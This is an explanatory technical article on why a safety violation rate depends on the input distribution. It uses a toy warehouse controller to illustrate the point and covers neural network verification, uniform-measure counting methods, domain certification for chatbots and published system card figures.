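# How the choice of inputs makes a safety violation rate meaningful or empty

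## What a violation rate measures and why the choice of inputs decides it

A violation rate measures how often an AI system breaks a safety rule. AI companies publish such rates when they release a language model, and engineers compute them for the neural networks that steer aircraft, vehicles and robots. The rate, usually given as a percentage, depends on the inputs used to test the system as well as on the system itself, just as a car's fuel consumption depends partly on the roads it is driven on. The same system can have a rate of 0% on one set of inputs and 100% on another, and both figures can be correct.

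### The terms in the definition

An input is whatever the system receives before it acts. For a chatbot, this is a prompt and the conversation before it, and for a controller, it is a set of sensor readings. A violation is an output or action that breaks a stated safety rule. The judge is the person, program or model that decides whether an output or action breaks the rule.

The judge for a controller can be a line of arithmetic, but the judge for a chatbot often has to apply a written policy to free text, and then it makes mistakes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report published alongside the model, describes one case. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on a test for hateful content, down from its predecessor's 0.943. OpenAI traced the drop to requests to translate text that contained forbidden content. Its policies allow such translations, so the judge had been counting permitted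 responses as violations.

The remaining term is the input distribution, the rule that says how likely each input is to turn up. It can be a formula ("every pair of numbers between 0 and 1 is equally likely") or a description of a source ("a conversation picked at random from last month's traffic"). Write D for the input distribution. The violation rate is then

R(D) = the probability, for an input x drawn from D, that the system's output on x is a violation.

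*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) defines the same quantity formally. The definition uses a space of possible inputs, a distribution D over that space, a model M that turns each input into an output, and a yes-or-no property C of outputs. The rate is the probability that C(M(x)) is "yes" when x is drawn from D. M is the system, and C combines the rule and its judge. Whoever measures the rate has to supply D separately.

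As a harmless stand-in for a safety violation, Wu and Hilton tested whether small language models would pick one particular token (a word or piece of a word) next. They used eight input distributions, including strings of hexadecimal characters, random English words and random Spanish words. They computed the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each distribution.

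Their models were deterministic because they always took the most likely next token. Chatbots in ordinary use usually choose words with some randomness, which adds a second source of chance, since the same prompt can give a safe answer one time and a violation the next. Each prompt x then has an elicitation probability p(x), the probability that it produces a violation, and R(D) is the average of p(x) over D. A rate of 1% could come from a model that always fails on one prompt in a hundred or from one that fails one time in a hundred on every prompt, and the difference matters once users can resend a prompt.

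### One controller and its rates

A small invented example makes the dependence on D exact. A controller drives a vehicle around a warehouse and must brake for obstacles. It takes two inputs, the vehicle's speed x1 and the light level x2, each on a scale from 0 to 1. It fails to brake, and so violates its rule, exactly when

x1 > 0.5 + 3·x2.

At speed 0.9 and light level 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.8, so the controller fails. Raising the light level to 0.2 raises the right-hand side to 1.1, and the controller brakes.

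The possible inputs form a square with sides of length 1. In complete darkness (x2 = 0), every speed above 0.5 is unsafe. As the light increases, the unsafe range shrinks and vanishes at x2 = 1/6, where the threshold reaches the top speed. The unsafe region is therefore a triangle with sides 1/2 and 1/6 along the edges of the square, and its area is ½ × ½ × 1/6 = 1/24, or about 4.2% of the square.

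What happens to the rate when this controller goes to work depends on the warehouse.

| Where the inputs come from | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| Every combination of speed and light equally likely | 4.2% |
| Unlit warehouse (x2 always 0), speeds spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 50% |
| Dark for a tenth of the time, fully lit for the rest, speeds spread evenly | 5% |
| A speed limiter keeps x1 at or below 0.5 | 0% |
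| An opponent picks the speed and the light | 100% |

The controller is the same in every row. Its violation rate can be any number r between 0 and 1, depending on the input distribution. A distribution that selects the failing input (0.9, 0.1) with probability r and the safe input (0.9, 0.2) with probability 1 − r gives a violation rate of r. The same construction works for every deterministic system with at least one failing input and one safe input.

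In the row for the partly lit warehouse, the 5% rate is close to the 4.2% for the whole square only because of the lighting schedule. If the lights were off half the time, the rate would be 25%, so the similarity between the two figures doesn't show that the area predicts the real rate.

Wu and Hilton worry about this kind of change. A model can behave well on average over its training distribution and still produce very bad outputs on rare inputs, and those inputs can become much more common when the mix changes. They single out the case where people change the mix on purpose, for example by writing jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training.

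### Three kinds of claim

People who say that a system is safe, or safe enough, usually have one of three claims in mind, and the controller separates them.

A worst-case guarantee is a proof that no input in a stated set causes a violation (or, for a system with random outputs, that none does so with more than a stated probability). *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard way to ask whether a neural network has such an input. The engineer writes a precondition, which fixes the inputs that count, and a postcondition, which describes the forbidden output. A program called a verifier then either finds a counterexample, which is an input that meets the precondition and produces the forbidden output, or proves that none exists. For the warehouse controller, with the whole square as precondition, (0.9, 0.1) is a counterexample. The claim "this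 controller never violates its rule" is therefore false in every row of the table, including the row with a rate of 0%. A narrower guarantee does hold in that row, namely that no input with x1 at or below 0.5 causes a violation.

A worst-case guarantee means that R(D) is zero for every distribution D on a set of inputs, so it requires choosing the set but not a distribution. It is the strongest of the claims, but it doesn't take into account how likely each input is.

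Marzari and colleagues point out that a yes-or-no verdict cannot rank two networks that each have at least one failing input. They propose counting the failing inputs instead. The result is the volume-based rate, the share of a stated input space that causes violations. It weights equal volumes equally, which is called the uniform measure. Their example is a toy network with two inputs between 0 and 1 whose output should never fall below zero. On a grid with steps of 0.01, 8,951 of the 10,201 possible inputs break this rule, a rate of 87.7%. The 4.2% for the warehouse controller is its volume-based rate.

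The term "violation rate" can mislead. Marzari and colleagues use it only for the equal-weight share, which they correctly read as the chance of a violation when someone samples inputs uniformly. But they also present the share as an estimate of "the probability of committing an unsafe action", having asked earlier how likely failures are "during a standard execution". The share gives that probability only if the network meets all its possible inputs equally often in service. Otherwise it can be far off, as in the example of the unlit warehouse.

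The third claim, the deployment-weighted rate, describes how often the system fails in service. It is the violation rate under the deployment distribution, the mix of inputs the system receives in real use (software engineers call this the operational profile). The rate is 50% in the unlit warehouse and 0% in the one with the speed limiter. It can't be determined from the controller alone, because the controller contains no information about the lights or the limiter.

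A deployment-weighted violation rate doesn't work well when attackers choose the inputs. If they can choose any input, the deployment distribution shrinks to the inputs that cause violations, and the rate becomes 100% once someone finds one. Real attackers have limited time and knowledge, so people who test for attacks report an attack success rate, the share of deliberate attempts that succeed under stated conditions.

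### When a rate is empty

If a report states that "the controller violates its rule 4.2% of the time" without specifying the distribution of inputs, a reader learns only that violations occur. The same controller could have any rate from 0% to 100%, depending on that distribution.

Naming the distribution is necessary, but a rate can still be empty if its distribution is irrelevant to the decision at hand. Suppose the sentence becomes "4.2% of all combinations of speed and light cause a violation", and this is true. The owner of the unlit warehouse who relies on it will underestimate the failure rate twelvefold, and the owner of the warehouse with the speed limiter may turn down a vehicle that would never have failed there. But the same figure is useful to an engineer who wants to know whether retraining the controller shrank the unsafe region.

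Under the worst possible distribution, any deterministic system with at least one failing input has a violation rate of 100%. A controller that fails in only one corner of the input space would therefore get the same score as one that never brakes. Always reporting this worst-case rate would avoid the choice of distribution, but it would only restate the verifier's yes-or-no verdict as a percentage.

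### Hard prompts and ordinary traffic

Published results for language models show the same difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card gives two results for harassment. The model scored 0.822 on a set of deliberately difficult conversations, which means that 17.8% of its responses broke the policy. For conversations broadly like recent ones on ChatGPT, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of turns would break the same policy. The first rate is roughly 320 times the second. The comparison is rough because the units differ (test conversations and conversation turns), but changing the units would not close a gap that large.

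The two figures are consistent because they are values of R(D) for two different D. OpenAI built the difficult set around cases that its existing models handled badly, after its models were scoring "close to perfectly" on an older set. It warns beside the results that "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic." Without that warning, the 17.8% would be an empty rate for anyone who wants to know how often ChatGPT's users will meet harassment. The 0.056% describes the model on its own, and OpenAI expects the rate in the finished product to be lower because other safeguards stop some of the bad outputs.

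A difficult test may not inflate every model's violation rate by the same factor, so the direction of change from one model to the next can differ from that in ordinary use. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the failure rate on difficult prompts in the sexual content category falls from 5.6% for GPT-5.5 to 5.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of the new family. In a simulation of ordinary ChatGPT traffic, the rate rises from 0.05% of turns to 0.07%, a 40% increase. Neither change is strong evidence, because the fall is small and the rise passed a lenient statistical test that did not adjust for the number of categories OpenAI was checking. Still, the difficult prompts alone would suggest that results in this category were steady or slightly better, while the simulation would suggest they were worse.

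Difficult prompts are still useful for detecting changes. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 29% of the difficult gore prompts, up from 20% for GPT-5.5. In *GPT-5.6*, the commentator thezvi treats this result as a warning sign, not because the gore itself is very worrying but because a developer who can't control it may have lost control of something else. For most of these categories, thezvi cares more about typical use and welcomes OpenAI's move towards reporting it, arguing that it matters little if a determined user can extract a hateful statement as long as such statements are rare in practice.

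That is a sound reason for hateful statements, where one more does limited damage, but a poor one where a single success could do great harm, because the person attempting it does not send average traffic. OpenAI classes GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, as its first model with a critical level of cybersecurity capability. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) keeps the warning about difficult prompts and adds a similar one to the tests for users under 18. OpenAI also reports how Astra fares against attackers who adapt during the conversation, in a test the model passes only if it withstands every one of a given number of attempts. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. A company deciding whether to use Astra on its own code would start with the coding simulation, and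 one worried about criminals among its customers would start with the attack tests.

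## Guarantees that cover every input in a stated set

Worst-case guarantees come from neural network verification. The verifier reports either "UNSAT" (unsatisfiable), meaning it has proved that no input in the stated set produces the forbidden output, or "SAT", meaning it has found a counterexample. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a proof is harder to produce and to check because it has to cover infinitely many inputs.

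### The controller as a network

A very small neural network computes the warehouse controller's braking rule:

f = ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2·ReLU(x1 − x2) + 0.5

ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. The controller brakes when f is 0 or more and violates its rule when f is negative. At the failing input (0.9, 0.1), f is 1 − 1.6 + 0.5 = −0.1.

The formula matches the earlier rule. Speed and light are never negative, so the first ReLU changes nothing. When x1 is at most x2, the second ReLU gives 0 and f = x1 + x2 + 0.5, which is always positive. When x1 is larger, f = 0.5 − x1 + 3·x2, which is negative exactly when x1 > 0.5 + 3·x2.

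With the formulas written out like this, it is easy to see that the region with x1 at or below 0.5 is safe. A verifier needs a method that also works for thousands of neurons. The simplest is interval bounds, which Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use as the basis of their verifier, ProVe. The method pushes a whole range of inputs through the network layer by layer and keeps only the lowest and highest value that each neuron could take. For speeds from 0 to 0.5 and light levels from 0 to 1:

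- x1 + x2 lies between 0 and 1.5, and so does its ReLU.
- x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 0.5, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 0.5.
- f therefore lies between 0 − 2·0.5 + 0.5 = −0.5 and 1.5 − 0 + 0.5 = 2.

The range includes negative numbers, so the result is inconclusive, although the true minimum of f in this region is 0. The calculation reached −0.5 by combining the smallest x1 + x2, which requires a speed of 0, with the largest x1 − x2, which requires a speed of 0.5. A range computed with interval bounds always contains the true range, so a lower bound of 0 would have proved that f is never negative in this region, but a negative lower bound may be a false alarm.

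Splitting the region reduces the error. Cut the speeds at 0.25. For the slower half, the lower bound is 0 − 2·0.25 + 0.5 = 0, which proves that half safe. For the faster half it is 0.25 − 2·0.5 + 0.5 = −0.25. Another cut clears the slower part of that half and leaves −0.125 for the rest. The bound keeps halving but never reaches 0, because f is exactly 0 at the corner (0.5, 0) and a sliver of speeds next to 0.5 always remains. ProVe deals with such slivers by stopping at a preset precision. (If the region ended at 0.49 instead, six cuts would finish the proof.)

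Splitting on the second neuron is enough to prove that no input with x1 at or below 0.5 causes a violation. Where x1 is at most x2, f = x1 + x2 + 0.5, which is at least 0.5. Where x1 is at least x2, f = 0.5 − x1 + 3·x2, which is at least 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0.

The best current verifiers combine splitting with tighter bounds. They bound each neuron by a linear function of the inputs, so the bounds account for both neurons receiving the same speed. On this region, a simple version of the method raises the lower bound from −0.5 to −1/6 before any splitting.

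### Why verification is hard

Each ReLU is either on (it passes its input through) or off (it gives 0). Once the on-off pattern is fixed, the network is a linear formula and is easy to check. But the number of patterns can double with every neuron. Checking the controller involved only two patterns. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision and are a standard test for verifiers, have 300 neurons each, so each network can have up to 2^300 patterns, or about 10^90.

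Good verifiers skip most patterns, but probably no method is fast on every network, because the problem is NP-complete. Marzari and colleagues credit the proof to a 2017 paper by Guy Katz and others, which translates a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a verification problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the puzzle is to choose true or false for each letter so that every clause holds. If true is 1 and false is 0, the neuron ReLU(c − a − b) gives 1 when this clause fails and 0 when it holds. With one such neuron per clause, the neurons add up to 0 exactly when the whole formula holds, and a few more neurons can rule out fractional inputs. A verifier that looks for an input with a sum of 0 is then solving the puzzle. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT formula, which computer scientists widely believe to be impossible.

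NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and many networks are easier to verify. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), who organise the field's annual competition, included 100 networks that encode 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* reports that four tools solved all of them.

### What verifiers can handle

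Eleven teams entered the 2026 competition, up from eight a year earlier (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. Its results depended heavily on the type of network and the set of inputs.

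| Networks | Inputs the precondition covers | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 45 networks of 300 neurons | Ranges of five measurements of the aircraft's situation | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for simple control tasks, up to about 4,000 parameters | Every state within fixed limits | 12 of 12 |
| VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters | Changes to between one and all of an image's pixels | 18 of 18 |
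| Indoor object classifiers | Tiny camera movements, such as 0.01 mm | 99 of 100 |
| Two vision transformers, under 80,000 parameters each | Every pixel changed by up to 1/255 of the brightness scale | 123 of 200 |

When researchers first verified the ACAS Xu networks, some problems took days and others never finished. Three tools can now settle all 186 problems, with a time limit of under two minutes per problem.

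The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is more than a thousand times larger than the vision transformers, but α,β-CROWN settled every VGG16 problem and left 77 of the transformer problems open. Transformers, the family of networks that includes language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. This is weak evidence because the benchmark's designers had removed the problems for which they could find counterexamples, so a tool that wrongly reported networks as safe would rarely be caught. ACT also lost points for ten wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere.

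Even the best verification tools can fail to reach an answer on networks that engineers trained with verification in mind. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 problems from six such image classifiers, allowing 1,000 seconds for each problem. The tool left 2,994 unsettled, including 14% of the problems from one classifier. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verifiers for large networks are usually "sound but incomplete": they may give no answer, but they should never declare an unsafe network safe.

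In practice, verifiers sometimes get answers wrong. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 wrong or unsupported answers, and α,β-CROWN gave one. Vibecheck, which came second, gave none, although its developers had Anthropic's Claude Code write it in two months. Rounding is a subtler problem, because many verifiers reason about exact numbers while the network runs on rounded ones. The controller's f falls to exactly 0 at the edge of the safe region, so a tiny rounding error near that edge could turn a proven "brake" into a violation. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to output proofs that other programs can check.

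### What the stated set leaves out

A proof holds for every input distribution on its set, so an engineer who has proved the controller safe for speeds up to 0.5 doesn't need to know the warehouse's lighting schedule. But the proof gives no information about inputs outside the set, and the sets in published results are often very small.

The camera benchmark is an extreme case, because a proof for movements of a hundredth of a millimetre doesn't cover a robot that rolls forward by a centimetre. For the vision transformers, the set is a tiny neighbourhood around each test image, and the proof shows only that the label stays the same within it. These networks mislabel about four in ten ordinary test images, so a user would meet many errors that the proofs don't address. Larger neighbourhoods are much harder to cover. In Kaulen's experiments on one set of small photographs, the best classifier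 was provably correct on 66% of test images when each pixel could change by 2/255. When each pixel could change by 8/255, the best result was 35%, even though Kaulen trained separate networks for the larger changes.

Covering the full range of every sensor avoids this problem for small controllers, as in the table's control tasks. The guarantee still applies only if real readings stay in that range. Suppose the warehouse vehicle has its speed limiter, but a faulty light sensor sends −0.2. At a speed of 0.3, f is 0.1 − 2·0.5 + 0.5 = −0.4, and the vehicle doesn't brake. The proof is still correct, because its precondition required a light level between 0 and 1.

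For text, even describing a sensible set is hard. One of the competition's benchmarks uses small classifiers that screen questions put to chatbots, including medical ones. Its designers rewrote each sentence in several ways and turned every version into a list of 30 numbers. The precondition is the smallest box that contains the results. A new paraphrase may fall outside this box, and many points inside it may not correspond to any sentence.

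### Why language models need a different statement

A guarantee for a chatbot has to be worded differently, because a language model gives every token in its vocabulary some probability of coming next. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it may be tiny but is not zero. So unless the software cuts off unlikely tokens, the claim "no prompt ever produces a forbidden response" is false for almost any model that samples its words at random. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* about models with safety training, whose probability of harmful output is often tiny but "rarely exactly zero".

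The useful guarantee is that the elicitation probability p(x) is at most some small number ε for every prompt x. The violation rate R(D) is an average of p(x), so it can't exceed ε for any distribution D.

Most certificates for language models are weaker than this. Nazeri and colleagues bound the probability for one fixed prompt at a time. *Lumos* (2025) combines a prompt with randomly sampled jailbreaks. For one prompt and 50 jailbreaks, it puts the probability of a safe answer from a small Llama model between 60% and 100%. Neither result covers new prompts.

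### Domain certification

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, obtain a bound that holds for every prompt. They consider a company that wants its health chatbot to discuss only health, whatever users type. The company names a set F of forbidden responses, such as instructions for tax fraud. Harmless gibberish can stay out of F, since nobody gains much by extracting it.

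Their definition has two steps. A model has an atomic certificate for a response y if, for every possible prompt, the probability that it answers with exactly y is at most a stated number. The model has a domain certificate at level ε if every response in F has an atomic certificate of ε or lower.

A procedure called VALID wraps around the chatbot to provide such certificates. It uses a capable general model L and a small guide model G, which was trained only on text in the permitted domain and never receives the user's prompt.

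1. L writes a candidate response y, which is N tokens long, to the prompt x.
2. VALID compares L(y|x), the probability that L gives y after that prompt, with G(y), the probability that G gives y with no prompt. It accepts y if L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN)·G(y), where the company chooses k.
3. If VALID rejects y, L tries again. After T failed attempts the chatbot declines to answer.

The bound follows from the acceptance test. In any one attempt, the chatbot can output y only if L writes it, which happens with probability L(y|x). If y fails the test for this prompt, the chatbot never outputs it. If y passes, then L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN)·G(y), because that is what passing means. So each attempt produces y with at most that probability, and T attempts give

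probability of answering y ≤ T · 2^(kN) · G(y).

The prompt does not appear on the right-hand side, so no jailbreak can raise the bound. With k = 8, one attempt and a forbidden response of 20 tokens, if G gives each token a probability of 1 in 4,096, or 2^−12, the bound is 2^(160 − 240) = 2^−80, or about 10^−24. If the response is instead ordinary medical text and G gives each token a probability of 1 in 16, the bound is 2^80. A bound above 1 restricts nothing, which is what the company wants for permitted answers.

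A prompt that orders L to repeat a forbidden sentence makes that sentence very likely under L, so VALID rejects the sentence. An attacker instead needs a prompt that makes the sentence unlikely enough to pass VALID's test, but L is then unlikely to write it.

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on medical questions, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 as L and a guide about a fortieth of that size. They used answers to non-medical questions to represent the forbidden set. They also tested Shakespeare's plays and computer science news as permitted domains. When they set k to reject 10% of permitted responses, 95% of the forbidden samples in each domain had a bound below 10^−10.

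A domain certificate is more demanding because it depends on the response in the list with the weakest bound. For the medical chatbot, a certificate at ε = 10^−5 meant rejecting 15% of permitted responses. On PubMedQA, a test of medical questions, the score fell from 73.4% for the unrestricted model to 66.7% with a certificate at 10^−5 and 47.7% with one at 10^−10.

To show what level a company might need, they imagine a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one forbidden response a year. That is about 315 million requests a year, so the tolerable probability is roughly 3 in a billion, and they recommend ε ≈ 10^−9. At 10^−5, the same service could produce up to about 3,150 forbidden responses a year.

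This calculation overstates what the certificate guarantees, because ε limits the probability of each forbidden response separately, while the company cares about the probability of getting any of them. There are countless ways to word advice on tax fraud. If a million of them each have a bound of 10^−9, the bounds add up to 10^−3, which would allow 315,000 such answers a year. The real number could be far lower, since these are upper limits, but the certificate doesn't prove that it is. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that adding up the bounds over all of F is infeasible. They also check the certificate only on a finite list of sample responses. The formula can give a bound for any other response, but nobody has shown that all of those bounds are small.

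The proof is possible because the guide doesn't see the prompt, but this also limits what the proof guarantees. "Once a year" is a fine answer from a tax chatbot asked how often a report is due, and VALID might also let the chatbot give that answer when asked how often to shower. A small guide may also fail to distinguish a correct medical statement from its opposite, so domain certification can keep a chatbot on its subject without ensuring that its advice is good.

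### How much a proof is worth

These proofs are most useful when nobody can predict the inputs. A test on last month's traffic may be out of date next month, and a test against known jailbreaks may miss a new one. A proof still holds in both cases, even for inputs an attacker chooses, as long as the inputs stay in the stated set.

One objection is that a single counterexample defeats the guarantee, however harmless it is. The warehouse controller fails at top speed in total darkness, but that input will never occur in a warehouse where the lights are always on. In the text benchmark, a counterexample may not even be something a person could type.

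A more serious objection is that a proof covers only the property someone wrote down. A controller that always brakes would satisfy "brakes for obstacles" but never deliver anything, and a chatbot that declines every request would earn any domain certificate. The controller's property also applies to one moment at a time, so it requires the vehicle to brake but not to stop before it hits something. Corsi and colleagues say that efficiently verifying requirements that span many steps is an open problem.

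Engineers can respond to a counterexample by retraining the network or by shrinking the stated set until the proof succeeds. Excluding speeds above 0.5 lets the proof for the warehouse controller succeed, but the vehicle's safety then depends on a speed limiter that the proof does not cover.

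## Violation rates that count every possible input equally

Computing a volume-based rate requires measuring the whole unsafe region, whereas ordinary verification stops at the first counterexample. Marzari and colleagues call this counting problem #DNN-Verification, where # means "number of" and DNN means "deep neural network". If the inputs lie on a grid, the rate is the number of violating points divided by the total number of points. If the inputs vary continuously, the rate is a ratio of lengths, areas or volumes.

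### An exact count

The exact algorithm uses an ordinary verifier and treats each region of the input space as follows:

1. The verifier looks for a violation in the region. If there is none, the region is wholly safe and adds nothing to the count.
2. If there is one, the verifier looks for a safe input. If there is none, the region is wholly unsafe and its full size goes into the count.
3. If the region contains both kinds of input, the algorithm cuts it in half and repeats the procedure on each half.

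For the warehouse controller, a cut at speed 0.5 shows that the slower half of the square is entirely safe. With cuts at light levels 0.5 and 0.25, three cuts show that seven-eighths of the square is safe. Later cuts isolate a first entirely unsafe block, with speeds above 0.75 and light levels below 1/16, which makes up 1.6% of the square. But the edge of the unsafe triangle slopes, so some pieces always contain both safe and unsafe inputs, however small they get. The count ends only if the inputs lie on a grid or the engineer sets a minimum piece size. On a grid with steps of 0.01, the controller fails at 442 of 10,201 points, or 4.3%, close to the true rate of 4.2%.

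The 87.7% for Marzari and colleagues' toy network comes from the same kind of grid. Exact counting quickly becomes impractical for larger networks. It took between three and four hours for networks with two inputs and two layers of 32 neurons, and with five inputs it had not finished after 24 hours.

A better algorithm is unlikely to remove this difficulty, because #DNN-Verification is #P-complete. Problems in #P involve counting a puzzle's solutions, not just deciding whether one exists, as in NP. The translation of 3-SAT used to prove that verification is NP-complete also matches the formula's solutions one-to-one with violating inputs. An algorithm that counts violations could therefore count the solutions of any 3-SAT formula, which is as hard as any problem in #P.

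### CountingProVe

Marzari and colleagues' answer is CountingProVe, a randomised algorithm that examines only a small piece of the space and scales up the result. One run works like this:

1. Sample inputs uniformly and keep the ones that cause violations.
2. Choose one of the input variables and cut the region at the median of those violations, so that each side has about half of them.
3. Toss a fair coin to decide which side to keep, and discard the other.
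4. After s cuts, when the remaining piece is small enough, count its violations exactly.

The estimate from the run is

2^(s − β) × (violating share of the final piece) × (final piece's share of the original space).

The factor 2^s makes up for the violations lost at each cut, and β is a small safety margin. For example, with β at 0, a single cut for the warehouse controller falls at the median speed among its violations, about 0.854. The faster side covers 14.6% of the square, and 14.2% of that side is unsafe, so the estimate is 2 × 0.142 × 0.146, or about 4.2%. The slower side is much larger and much safer, but it also gives 4.2%.

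A badly placed cut at speed 0.5 would give 0% on one side and 8.3% on the other, but the two sides still average 4.2%, and the proof depends on this. Each violating input remains after s coin tosses with probability 1/2^s wherever the cuts fall, so the average estimate is the true rate times 2^−β. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity exceeds 2^β times its average with probability at most 2^−β, so the probability that one run overshoots the true rate is at most 2^−β. CountingProVe performs t runs and reports the lowest estimate, which is too high only if every run overshoots, and this happens with probability at most 2^(−βt).

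In the experiments, β was 0.02 and t was 350, so the lower bound is wrong with probability at most 2^−7, or 0.8%. For an upper bound, CountingProVe puts a lower bound on the safe share and subtracts it from 100%. (Since either bound could be wrong, the confidence in the whole interval is about 98.4%, slightly below the 99% that Marzari and colleagues state.)

For one of the two-input networks, CountingProVe took 34 minutes to give an interval from 54.13% to 57.5%. The exact count took 196 minutes and gave 55.22%. Marzari and colleagues then tested 34 of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks on the rule that a network must not rate "clear of conflict" as the worst advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The exact count did not finish on any of them within 24 hours. CountingProVe took about four hours per network, and its intervals averaged 2.8 percentage points wide.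 For the network numbered 2.7, the interval ran from 2.35% to 5.22%.

The method was meant partly to rank networks that all fail somewhere, but these intervals can't rank the 34 networks because they all overlap. The highest lower bound is 2.35%, and the lowest upper bound is 2.50%. The intervals also can't show that a network is safe. All 45 ACAS Xu networks obey a second rule, but the five intervals that Marzari and colleagues report for it run from 0% to upper bounds between 2.3% and 2.9%.

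Random sampling is much simpler and gives a tighter estimate in far less time. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, ran a million uniformly random inputs through network 2.1 in 0.6 seconds and found that 0.75% broke the rule. With that many samples, the margin of error at 99% confidence is about 0.02 percentage points. CountingProVe took 246 minutes to place the same rate between 0.45% and 5.01%.

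This doesn't contradict the hardness result, which concerns exact counts. Random sampling can estimate the rate to within a fixed absolute error with little computation, but it can't distinguish a rate of zero from one too small to show up in the sample. CountingProVe isn't much help with such small rates either. Corsi and colleagues report that its estimates are poor below about 1%, where they switch to a full verifier. So for most purposes, an engineer should estimate the volume-based rate by sampling and use a verifier to check whether it is zero.

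### Where the failures are

A percentage or an interval doesn't show an engineer which inputs to fix, so *Enumerating Safe Regions* uses ε-ProVe, which returns a list of boxes that together cover most of the safe part of the input space. ε-ProVe draws 3,500 random inputs from a box and labels the box safe if all of them are safe, or unsafe if all of them are violations. Otherwise it cuts the box in half and tests each half the same way, stopping at a preset smallest size.

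The label "safe" is statistical here. If more than 0.5% of a box were unsafe, the chance that 3,500 random inputs would all miss the unsafe part would be below 0.995^3,500, or about 1 in 40 million. Even with 10,000 boxes, ε-ProVe therefore gives 99.9% confidence that no "safe" box is more than 0.5% unsafe.

On ACAS Xu network 2.1, ε-ProVe returned 2,462 safe boxes in 27 seconds, covering 97.47% of the space. Its guarantee allows up to 0.5% of that volume, or 0.49% of the whole space, to be unsafe. The network's total violation rate is only about 0.75%, so nearly two-thirds of its violations could lie inside boxes labelled safe. For network 3.3, the first 3,500 samples were all safe, so ε-ProVe labelled the entire space safe in 0.4 seconds. The label was correct, but the proof came from a conventional verifier, which Marzari and colleagues ran as a check.

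Anyone who later learns which inputs are common can reweight a map of the failures, which they can't do with a single rate. For example, an engineer can work out the 50% rate for the unlit warehouse from the shape of the warehouse controller's unsafe triangle, but not from the 4.2% figure alone.

### When the share is a probability

In the notation R(D), the volume-based rate is R(U), where U is the uniform measure, so it matches the rate in service only if inputs arrive uniformly. A robot's inputs are unlikely to do so, because its last move determines what its sensors detect next. This mattered in an experiment by Corsi and colleagues, who trained 25 agents to cross a grid without hitting obstacles. They ran each agent for about 120,000 steps, and none collided. ProVe then searched the same agents' input spaces and found violations in 0.05% to 0.09% of the volume.

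If the agents had been equally likely to meet every input, even the lowest of those rates would imply 60 violations per agent. The expected number is smaller because the safety rules apply only when an obstacle is next to the agent. But even if they applied at only a tenth of the steps, the 25 agents together should have had about 150 collisions, and they had none. The volume-based rate was too high for ordinary runs because the agents evidently stayed away from the inputs on which they fail. When Corsi and colleagues started the agents near those inputs, collision rates rose to between 1% and 2%, above the volume-based rate.

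### The same failures on three scales

A uniform measure also requires a choice of scale. Suppose a robot's distance sensor covers 0.01 to 100 metres, and the robot breaks its safety rule whenever an obstacle is closer than 1 metre. If every distance in metres is equally likely, the violation rate is 0.99/99.99, or about 1%.

Engineers often feed a network the logarithm of a distance instead, because the difference between 10 and 20 centimetres matters more to a robot than the difference between 80.1 and 80.2 metres. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the sensor's range runs from −2 to 2, and the failures occupy the half below 0. Weighting all values on this scale equally gives a violation rate of 50%, although the robot behaves as before. A stereo camera measures the shift between two images, which is proportional to 1 divided by the distance. Equal weighting on that scale gives a rate of 99%.

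Changing from metres to feet would make no difference, because it stretches every distance by the same factor, but a logarithm stretches short distances far more than long ones. If inputs are uniform in the logarithm of distance, their density at distance d is proportional to 1/d, so a distance near 10 centimetres is a hundred times as likely as one near 10 metres.

The choice of scale can also reverse a ranking. Compare the first robot with a second one that fails only when an obstacle is between 50 and 60 metres away:

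| Quantity with uniform weighting | Robot that fails below 1 m | Robot that fails from 50 to 60 m |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1% | 10% |
| Logarithm of distance | 50% | 2% |
| 1 divided by distance | 99% | 0.003% |

This is a version of Bertrand's paradox. In 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. Choosing the chord's two endpoints uniformly at random on the circle gives a probability of 1/3. Choosing its distance from the centre uniformly gives 1/2, and choosing its midpoint uniformly from inside the circle gives 1/4. Each method treats something different as equally likely, and neither "a random chord" nor "a random input" specifies what that should be.

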